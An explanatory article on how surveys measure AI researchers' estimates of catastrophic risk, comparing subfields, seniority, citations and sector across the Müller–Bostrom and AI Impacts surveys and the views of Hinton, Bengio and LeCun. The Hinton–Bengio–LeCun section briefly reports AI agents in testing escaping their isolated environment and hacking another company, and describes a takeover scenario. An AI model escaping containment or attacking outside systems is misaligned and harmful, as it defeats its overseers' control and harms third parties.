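# Differences in AI risk estimates across machine learning subfields, seniority and research impact

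## How surveys measure expertise and concern about AI

Since 2012, several research teams have asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The probability a respondent gives is their *catastrophe estimate*. These estimates differ widely even among people in the same field, and some of the teams have compared them across research areas, levels of seniority, citation records and employers. A steady rise or fall in estimates as some measure of expertise increased would be an *expertise gradient*.

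The main survey series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 among researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Other teams have used the survey's questions, often with changes. Many of those questions refer to *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

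### Asking about concern

The most direct way to measure concern about AI is to ask for a probability. Grace and colleagues used three versions of this question and gave each respondent one at random. In the basic version, respondents estimate the chance of "future AI advances" leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version replaces the cause with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a limit of 100 years to the basic wording.

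Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the version of the question that specifies it should draw answers no higher than the basic version. In 2023, however, it drew a median of 10%, against 5% for the basic version. Wording alone can apparently shift answers by as much as the group differences a subgroup analysis is meant to detect. The outcome is also ambiguous. AI Impacts acknowledges in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that nobody can tell how much of an answer refers to literal extinction and how much to disempowerment, and some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction.

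Respondents to the same survey also answered a *five-outcome question*, in which they assumed that HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% among five long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. Extinction was only an example of an extremely bad outcome, so respondents could also include a permanent worldwide dictatorship in that category. In 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the means for the three versions of the direct question were between 14% and 19%. One would expect the opposite, because the five-outcome question assumes HLMI and defines disaster more loosely. Dividing a fixed 100% may lower estimates for the worst category, though the survey did not test that explanation.

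Surveys can list the same outcomes but define HLMI differently. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) report asking researchers in 2019 about the same five outcomes, but for most of their sample they defined HLMI as machines that outperform the median paid worker on more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. This is a lower bar than a definition that covers every task, so respondents may well expect different consequences from it.

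Other surveys present a statement and ask whether respondents agree. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked natural language processing researchers, who work on software that handles human language, whether it is "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The percentage who agree is not a probability of catastrophe. Someone who puts the risk at 2% might call it plausible, while someone who puts it at 10% might not. The statement also covers catastrophes short of extinction, since humanity could survive a nuclear war. A questionnaire in *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) uses the blunter statement "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind", with answers from 1 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement). These ratings measure strength of agreement, so a 3 does not mean a 30% probability.

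Some surveys also ask respondents to rate or rank their concerns. Grace and colleagues listed eleven scenarios, from deepfakes to powerful AI systems with the wrong goals, and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. They point out that a high rating could mean a respondent thinks the scenario is especially likely, especially disastrous, or both. Ranking loses even more information. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts named their top three concerns out of 24 AI risks, and weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%. An expert who left extinction-related risks out of the top three might still think extinction fairly likely.

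That panel also estimated probabilities of "catastrophic outcomes", but used "catastrophic" in a much weaker sense. The study's report, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives as examples more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, within about five years. A million deaths is roughly one person in 8,000 worldwide. The panel put the chance of such an outcome above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, but its figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction risk.

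The format of the answer matters too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked an audience at Harvard University an adapted version of the basic AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers attribute the gap partly to the audience having chosen to attend. Other possible reasons they list are their addition of the word "unimpeded" to the question, the use of bands instead of numbers chosen by respondents, and the two years between the surveys.

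In a more extreme case, a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to estimate extinction risk in the form "1-in-X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those given in the ordinary format. An answer of "5%" may therefore sometimes express only a vague sense that the chance is small. AI Impacts replies that a person who really believed in a one-in-a-million risk would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, that nobody seems to have replicated the finding, and that the lower numbers need not be more reliable. These points are reasonable, but they do not establish what respondents mean by 5%.

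### Measuring expertise

Survey teams have mostly used subfield, career stage, research impact and sector to measure expertise. These traits are convenient because respondents can report them in seconds or survey teams can look them up, but none of them measures what a respondent knows about advanced AI.

*Subfield* is the respondent's research area within AI, such as computer vision, robotics or AI safety. Grace and colleagues asked respondents which area they had worked in longest. They note that some areas are named after methods, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by reward), and others after tasks, such as speech recognition, so one person's work can fit several labels. People also choose their subfields, and a researcher who already fears a catastrophe has a reason to move into AI safety. High estimates among AI safety specialists could therefore reflect who joined the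 area as well as what they learned there.

*Career stage* means seniority, which survey teams measure by job title, years in the field or the year a PhD began. These measures can give different results. For example, a professor who changed areas two years ago has a senior title but only two years in the field. Seniority is also hard to separate from age and generation, since people who began a PhD in 2003 trained in a very different discipline from those who began in 2018. The *Orchestrating GenAI* questionnaire has a single question on "academic level", with options that range from undergraduate to senior faculty and also include junior and senior industry researcher, so the answers mix career stage with type of employer.

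The usual measures of *research impact* are total citations and the h-index, the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 50, 20, 6, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, while one with a single paper cited 10,000 times has an h-index of 1. Both measures can only grow with time, so they favor older researchers, and they reflect the popularity of a topic as well as insight. They also exclude research that companies don't publish. The data can be rough. To compare people who answered the 2023 survey with people who did not, Grace and colleagues made "best guesses" about citations and other traits from public sources, for samples of 369 and 589 people.

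*Sector* records whether someone works at a university or in a company. It puts a researcher who trains the most capable models in the same category as one who improves a retailer's recommendations, and it has no clear category for people who work in both sectors. Sampling adds to the problem, because teams that find respondents through conference papers miss company staff who do not publish. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the 2024 AI Impacts survey, relays the survey team's view that the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies for this reason. Sector also differs from the other three traits because an employer gives a researcher interests and colleagues as well as knowledge.

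Participation affects all of these comparisons. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. If worried researchers in one group are more likely to respond than those in another, the survey can show a difference between the groups that does not exist.

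### Reading a difference between groups

Reports of these surveys usually give the median (the middle answer) or the mean (the average). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the basic direct question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, because a minority of very high answers raised the mean but not the median. Journalists sometimes confuse the two; IFLScience reported the 5% as the mean.

The median can also be unstable, because respondents favour round numbers and give many answers at 5% and 10% but few in between. In a group of 101 people where 51 answer 5% and 50 answer 10%, the median is 5%, but it doubles if one person moves from 5% to 10%. Something similar may have happened between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, when the median went from 5% to 10% while the mean, by Portfolio's figures for 2024, rose only to 18.3%.

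Bunching can also hide a real difference between groups. Suppose that in one group of 101 people, 40 answer 1%, 21 answer 5% and 40 answer 10%. In a second group of the same size, 10 answer 1%, 45 answer 5% and 46 answer 50%. Both medians are 5%, but the means are about 5% and 25%. The shares answering 10% or more are about 40% and 46%, so comparing them would also miss most of the difference. The wording of a threshold matters too. Grace and colleagues describe the same results as "at least" 10% in one place and "greater than" 10% in another, but only the first includes the many people who answered exactly 10%.

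Chance is the other difficulty. The *standard error* of a mean indicates how far it would typically stray if the survey drew a fresh sample of the same size. It equals the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread, divided by the square root of the number of people:

standard error = s / √n

Answers to the basic direct question in 2023 had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that spread, the mean of a group of 30 people has a standard error of 23/√30, or about 4.2 points, and the mean of a group of 1,000 has one of 23/√1,000, or about 0.7. The standard error of the difference between the two means is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 4.3 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if it exceeds roughly twice that figure, here about 8.4 points. If the large group averaged 16%, the small one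 would have to average below about 8% or above about 24% for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Many groups are far smaller than 1,000. When Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four citation bands to compare their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, each band held between 53 and 63 people. With the same spread of 23 points, a survey would need about 330 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points. "No significant difference" between small groups is therefore weak evidence that they agree. These calculations are approximate for small groups because catastrophe estimates cluster near zero, with a long tail of high values. The calculations also don't account for errors from question wording or from who chose to take part.

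Some surveys report results for overlapping groups. Grace and colleagues report seniority by cumulative thresholds, such as at least 100, 1,000 and 10,000 citations, so the most cited researchers belong to all three groups. Comparing these groups therefore understates any difference between the most cited researchers and the rest.

The more comparisons a team makes, the more false positives it should expect. At the conventional 5% level, 20 independent comparisons between groups that do not differ have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Comparing several categories on each of four measures of expertise, across three or four questions about risk, takes more than 20 comparisons. Grace and colleagues ran 39 tests comparing 2022 and 2023 forecasts. If nothing had changed, about two would have passed the 5% level by chance, but 13 passed. Under the Bonferroni correction,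 a strict adjustment that divides the 5% by the number of tests, only the change in the HLMI forecast remains significant. An isolated subgroup difference deserves more trust if the team predicted it in advance or if a second survey also finds it.

### From a difference to a conclusion

The statistics above can show whether two groups give different estimates, but it is harder to establish whether expertise explains the difference. Highly cited researchers are older on average, and they may also differ from other researchers in subfield, region and employer. If the survey recorded these traits, a regression can estimate the association between citations and concern among people who share them. The results can depend heavily on which variables the model includes. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis of HLMI forecasts, the region of a researcher's undergraduate degree significantly predicted the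 forecast date when the model included only background traits. Once they added features of the survey itself, the framing of the question was the only significant predictor. Adding controls can also hide part of the effect of experience. This happens if experience changes people's estimates by making them think harder about the risk, and the model controls for how much they have thought about it.

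No regression on survey answers can settle which group is more likely to be right, because nobody can yet check these estimates against an outcome. Grace and colleagues call their respondents experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting, and it is open to dispute whether skill in machine learning is the relevant expertise. A large and robust gap between two groups would mean that at least one of them is wrong on average, but it would not show which.

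## The most cited AI researchers in 2012–13 and today

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom, two philosophers at the University of Oxford, sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, one of which was the 100 most cited authors in AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports the results, which allow an early comparison of how highly cited researchers and others viewed the danger from advanced AI.

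In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie described a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that included a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered the question called the risk negligible, most of the rest substantial, and a few overwhelming. Michie's brief account does not compare the answers of more and less prominent scientists.

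### The four groups

The philosophy group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. Most of its members did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.

The AGI group came from two conferences in Oxford in December 2012, one on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad abilities at roughly the human level) and one on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted one and organised the other. The vast majority of this group did technical work, and they believed that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence.

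The Greek group consisted of members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, a professional body that admits only published AI researchers. For the most cited group, Müller and Bostrom selected the living authors with the most citations in Microsoft Academic Search, a database of scholarly papers, in May 2013. These authors were older and more senior than the average academic, and many were American.

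Most people received a personal link and up to two reminders. The Greek association did not share individual addresses, so its members received the request through a mailing list. A few people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom sent them a single questionnaire but counted their replies in each group, so the total of 170 may include some people twice.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
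|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% |

### Dates and outcomes

Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is a lower bar than the AI Impacts definition, which covers every task. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, on the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The medians were:

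| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

These figures exclude respondents who answered "never", which 4% did for the 50% date and 16.5% for the 90% date. The AI Impacts summary page *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most cited authors, but those dates are for all groups combined.

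Respondents then answered an early form of the five-outcome question, with "existential catastrophe" in brackets after "extremely bad". The means were:

| Group | Extremely bad | On balance bad | More or less neutral | On balance good | Extremely good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 18% | 17% | 23% | 24% | 17% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 24% | 12% | 12% | 25% | 28% |
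| Greek AI association | 6% | 13% | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| 100 most cited authors | 8% | 13% | 19% | 40% | 20% |
| All | 18% | 13% | 17% | 28% | 24% |

On average, the most cited authors assigned an 8% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a third of the AGI group's figure and less than half of the philosophy group's. Differences in when the groups expected HLMI do not explain this. The philosophy group and the most cited authors had almost the same median year for a 50% chance of HLMI, and the outcome question assumed that HLMI would exist.

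A better explanation for part of the gap is that the AGI group expected HLMI to change the world more, for better or worse. They gave the two extreme outcomes a combined probability of 52%, compared with 28% among the most cited authors. Their median chance that machines would greatly surpass humans in most professions within 30 years of HLMI was 90%, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. But the philosophy and Greek groups had similar medians on that question (60% and 55%), and their mean probabilities for an "extremely bad" outcome still differed, at 18% and 6%.

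Müller and Bostrom's best-known result is that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure depends heavily on the mix of respondents. The two conference groups supplied 68% of the replies, including 42% from the AGI group. The estimate was 21% among the most cited authors and 19% among the Greek researchers. The poll's results page on the PT-AI conference website gives slightly different overall means, including 19% for "extremely bad", but they add up to 110%. Scaling them to total 100% lowers "extremely bad" to about 17%, close to the paper's figure.

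### What the comparison can show

Only 29 of the most cited authors replied, so one person changing their answer from 0% to 100% would raise the group's mean by more than three points. Müller and Bostrom do not report how widely the answers on outcomes varied, but answers to the basic question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had a standard deviation of 23 points. If that figure roughly applies here, the 16-point gap between the AGI group and the most cited authors has a standard error of about 5 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The 10-point gap with the philosophy group has a standard error of about 5.5 points and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. These tests may be too strict, because answers probably varied less in a group that averaged only 8%.

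Even a gap too large to be due to chance could have a cause other than citations. The Greek researchers are the most useful comparison because they also worked in AI and most probably did not know Müller or Bostrom. If being highly cited made people less worried, the Greek group should have given a higher figure than the most cited authors. Its figure was two points lower, but that difference is meaningless between groups this small. The two groups also differed in nationality and age, which could hide a real effect of citations.

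Interest in general AI separates the groups better than the contrast Müller and Bostrom draw between "theoretical" groups (philosophy and AGI) and "technical" ones (Greek and most cited). By their own description, most of the AGI group did technical work. People who thought general AI was feasible and important had more reason to attend a conference about it, and their view of the field was unusual in other ways. For example, 46% of the AGI group named whole brain emulation, the copying of a brain in software, among the approaches that might contribute most to HLMI, compared with none of the most cited researchers.

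Respondents also rated their own expertise in technical AI work, averaging 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 9, and 107 of the 170 gave computer science as their discipline. The paper does not break down the outcomes by discipline or expertise, so it does not show whether computer scientists in the AGI group resembled those in the other groups. Some later surveys recorded citations for researchers drawn from the same conferences, which partly solves this problem.

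### Who did not reply

Of the 100 most cited authors, 71 did not answer. If they had given "extremely bad" an average probability of 2%, the mean for the whole list would have been about 4%, compared with about 17% if they had given it 20%.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who thought HLMI was unlikely or a confused idea would refuse to take part. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing AI and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, told them that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". To check for this bias, they picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy group and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Only three did. The two from the most cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's mean and median. The one from the philosophy group expected it earlier than that group's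 mean but later than its median.

Müller and Bostrom reported finding no support for the worry, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence. They compared only the dates, so the check cannot show whether non-respondents were more or less afraid of a catastrophe, a limit they do not discuss. The 25 people who still refused may also have been the most sceptical.

The invitation could have influenced replies as well. In their letter to the most cited authors, the organisers said that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Recipients who considered the subject silly could guess from the title that the organisers took it seriously. The conference participants already knew the organisers, which probably helps explain the higher response rates among participants.

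### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Only about 40% of the respondents in 2012–13 listed artificial neural networks among the most promising approaches to HLMI. Neural networks have since become the basis of the leading AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. All three have recently spoken about the danger from AI, and they disagree sharply about it.

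Hinton, who also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the one who gives numerical estimates. In December 2024 he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026). On 9 September 2026, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked whether he saw a "greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans" within a decade. He replied that "a 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026). He added that nobody knew how to give a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* The presenter proposed both the figure and the deadline, so Hinton's answer is better evidence of what he finds reasonable than of what he would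 have said unprompted.

In the same interview, Hinton said his time horizon had shrunk from 30–50 years to 10–20 and then to perhaps ten or less, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). The next month he again put the risk at 10–20%, but over the coming decades. The two answers are compatible if most of the risk falls in the first decade, but a constant 10% per decade would add up to about 27% over thirty years.

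Hinton does not treat these numbers as measurements. When Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," Hinton replied that nobody could accurately calculate the risk of a technology that had never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). In October Hinton told *The Guardian* that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, says he compared the situation to a car with a 10% chance of overturning, which nobody would get into. 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) reports that in early November he said he did not consider himself a "doomer", though humanity might turn out to have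 been better off without AI.

His most recent warning, on 11 November 2026, relies on the judgment of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. He said he had been attending Christiano's talks and found it terrifying that a takeover could come within 18 months. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Christiano considers the odds of a takeover roughly even if companies build as fast as they can and nobody intervenes. By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems rather than humans decide what happens on Earth, which need not involve extinction.

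Bengio has expressed similar alarm, but mostly without numbers. He signed a 2023 statement, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". In September 2026 he told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026). Around the same time he told CTV News that harmful side effects could reach "up to the extinction of humanity", according to Yeni Şafak's *Canadian AI pioneer warns of human extinction threat*. He also said that people could still put safeguards in place. By 24 November he was warning, "We're racing towards huge dangers", according to a CBS News headline.

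LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of AMI Labs, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October 2026 in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but he used the phrase about recent incidents with rogue AI agents. In Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that AI will improve gradually in many areas, so an all-powerful system will not suddenly appear. On 22 November, he accused Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, of "hyping the dangers" to get open models banned. The post, quoted in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), is about control of the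 technology and gives no probability of extinction.

The three scientists draw opposite lessons from the same events. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hinton saw this as science fiction coming true. Bengio said the summer's events showed AI systems that have "their own goals" and can escape. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the isolation was "leaky and horribly designed". The incident did not settle their disagreement about whether such failures are ordinary engineering mistakes or early signs of systems that people cannot control.

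### What three scientists can show

Hinton and Bengio are worried and LeCun is not, so there is no strict rule that top researchers are worried or that they are not. The three disagree even though they have similar seniority and won the same prize for related work. The evidence from citation counts is also mixed. Bengio, whom CBS News calls the most cited living scientist, is worried, but the most cited group in 2012–13 was less worried than the people at the AGI conference.

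More highly cited researchers could still tend to be more concerned, even though LeCun is an exception. But three scientists, two of them worried, are too few to establish such a tendency. Even if the three were a random sample of all highly cited researchers, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share who are worried would run from about 9% to 99%.

A prize committee chose Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for one line of research, and journalists keep returning to them because they are famous and disagree, so they are not a random sample. Some coverage also selects people by their opinion. The International Business Times article presents five experts who think AI could end the human species, including Hinton and Bengio, so it cannot show how common that view is. The three also did not all answer the same question. Hinton responded to a probability and a deadline, while LeCun described how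 worried he was.

Hinton's 10% is also less unusual among researchers than the reaction to it suggests. The most cited authors in 2012–13 gave an average probability of 8% to an "extremely bad" outcome, though they were assuming HLMI and had no deadline. Answers to the basic question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which also had no deadline, had a mean above 10% and a median below it. Hinton's figure is more alarming than these because it covers only ten years.

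## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

Müller and Bostrom recruited their four groups in different ways, which could explain part of the gap between highly cited authors and everyone else. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from a fixed list of conferences and journals. It recruits students the same way as professors, and company staff the same way as university staff, which makes comparisons between them fairer. Its samples are also much larger, with 5,448 responses across the four rounds, though some researchers probably took part more than once.

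### The four rounds

In 2016 and 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added a third (ICLR), two conferences that cover AI more broadly (AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It kept these six venues in 2024.

| Round | Venues | Invited | Replied | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
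| 2022 | 2 | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 6 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The 2023 row counts only the invitations that went to working addresses, which were 18,459 of the 20,066 emails sent, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2024 row counts every address the team wrote to. If 8% of those were dead, as in 2023, the 2024 response rate among working addresses was about 11%.

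Portfolio reports that the team also removed people it had invited by mistake in 2024, which left 1,580 of the 2,052 for analysis. The 2023 round was larger, although AI Impacts' results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the 2024 round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

AI Impacts tries to keep people's opinions about AI risk from influencing whether they take part. In the 2023 invitation, it described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid respondents about $50 each. Before the survey opened, it asked test respondents to think aloud as they answered, to find out how they understood the questions.

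In 2023, 2,704 people answered the five-outcome question. The direct question about extinction or disempowerment had 1,321 answers in its basic version, 661 in the version about loss of control and 655 in the version with a 100-year limit. The main results of the four rounds were:

| Round | Median catastrophe estimate (basic question) | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Share who want more AI safety research |
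|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | not asked | 2061 | 49% |
| 2022 | 5% | 2060 | 68% |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 | 70% |
| 2024 | 10% | 2042 | 72% |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, and later changes to its code and data cleaning moved it by a year.

The five-outcome question first appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), by Katja Grace and four co-authors, reports median answers of 20% for "extremely good", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad". By 2022 the median for "extremely good" had halved to 10%, where it stayed in 2023. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in all three surveys.

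Grace and colleagues report that the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, so an earlier date did not coincide with a worse expected outcome.

Part of the fall may come from people who abandoned the 2022 survey. Only 73% of those who started it reached the end, compared with 95% in 2023, and 559 of the 738 answered the five-outcome question. If the other 179 would all have put "extremely bad" at 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6% instead of 14%. That assumption is extreme, and it still leaves a small fall unexplained, but it is quite possible that the people who left were somewhat less worried than those who stayed.

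### Why the median doubled in 2024

Respondents' opinions changed much less than the median catastrophe estimate, which rose from 5% to 10% and has been the main focus of press coverage of the 2024 round.

Few answers fell between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the respondents answer 10% or more. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more on the basic question, 51% on the version about loss of control and 41% on the version with a time limit, or about 47% overall when weighted by the number of answers. In 2024, the figure for the three versions together was 51% of 1,489 respondents, Portfolio reports. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report, gives the 10% median for the same 1,489 answers. A rise of four or five percentage points in the share of respondents answering 10% or more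 therefore moved the median from 5% to 10%.

The difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A change in who replied is harder to rule out. For example, opinion could have stayed the same while 11% of the researchers who put the risk at 10% or more replied in 2024, compared with 9% of the others. The overall response rate would still have been about 10%, and the more worried group would have made up just over half of the respondents.

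Other answers from 2024 suggest a modest shift at most. The share of respondents who would feel most optimistic with "much slower" AI progress rose from 5% to 9%. But the share with substantial or extreme concern fell slightly, from 86% to 83% for false information and from 79% to 77% for the manipulation of public opinion. The team published these answers in September 2026 but collected them in December 2024, so they also predate the AI incidents of summer 2026.

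Estimates varied far more among researchers in the 2024 sample than between that sample and the previous one. A quarter put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter at 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from this that the field cannot agree on anything. The spread also limits how much any measure of expertise could explain. If the senior half of a sample averaged five percentage points higher than the junior half, and individual answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, as on the basic question in 2023, seniority would account for only about 1% of the variance in estimates. Such a gap might be real and worth knowing about, but seniority would be almost useless for predicting an individual researcher's answer.

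Portfolio and SMARTmania give 2024 results only for the whole sample. The comparisons by expertise below come from the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

### Seniority and citations

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al.) found that neither seniority nor citation count predicted when researchers in the 2016 round expected HLMI. In the 2023 round, time in the field and citation count also had no significant effect on expected HLMI dates. However, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI considerably earlier than others in every round from 2016 to 2023.

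These findings are about timing, though people sometimes cite them as though they were about risk. Researchers who expect HLMI sooner do not necessarily think it is more dangerous. In the 2012–13 poll, the philosophers and the most cited authors expected HLMI at almost the same time, yet the philosophers gave an extremely bad outcome more than twice the probability.

The main evidence on risk itself is a single statement by Grace and colleagues, that seniority "had little effect" on the probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome in the 2023 five-outcome question. This is a claim about the size of the effect, whereas a finding of "no significant effect" can easily result from small groups. The claim is more informative if the groups were large.

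The groups could have been large, because 2,704 people answered the question. If the team compared the most senior tenth with everyone else, and answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of three points would be statistically significant. The real threshold is probably lower, since answers to the five-outcome question averaged only 9% and are likely to have varied less. A gap of ten points between senior and junior researchers would almost certainly show up in a sample this size. A gap of one or two points could be missed, even though it would not be trivial against an average of 9%.

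The sample also has a limited range of experience. Grace and colleagues report that respondents had spent a median of five years in the area of AI where they had worked longest. A comparison by time in the field therefore mostly compares doctoral students, postdocs and people in the first years of a job with one another. An effect that appeared only after twenty years would have to be detected in a small part of the sample. The team's citation groups overlap, which similarly reduces the contrast with the most cited researchers.

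The two rounds show no sign that estimates rise or fall with career stage or research impact. The evidence against a steep trend in catastrophe estimates is fairly good for career stage but weaker for citations, because the finding with explicit citation bands is about predicted dates, not catastrophe.

### Sector, venue and subfield

University and company researchers both had a median catastrophe estimate of 5% in 2023. AI Impacts uses this comparison to check whether its own reputation biased the survey. People who recognised the team might expect questions about AI risk, and if worried people were then keener to answer, the estimates would be too high. AI Impacts reasons that recognition is probably more common in industry than in universities, and among people who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Europe or Asia. All of these groups had medians of at least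 5%, so it concludes that recognition does not explain the result.

However, equal medians are weak evidence that the two sectors agree, because answers bunch at 5% and 10%. The medians could be equal even if 20% of university researchers and 49% of company researchers answered 10% or more. Each sector's mean or full distribution of answers would show much more.

Grace and colleagues compared respondents by venue to check whether expanding from two venues to six had changed the sample. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and their opinions closely resembled those of the full sample. This comparison understates any difference between the groups because the full sample includes the NeurIPS and ICML respondents. If they averaged five points more than the remaining 42%, they would exceed the full sample by only about two points. However, Grace and colleagues also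 report that respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the two original ones.

Both sides of this comparison contain many machine learning researchers, because the new venues include ICLR and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* as well as AAAI and IJCAI, which also publish work on planning, logic and other areas. The comparison therefore doesn't cleanly separate machine learning from the rest of AI. The six venues leave out the main specialist conferences in computer vision, natural language processing and robotics. Researchers from those areas can take part only if they have also published at one of the six, and they may not be typical of their subfields.

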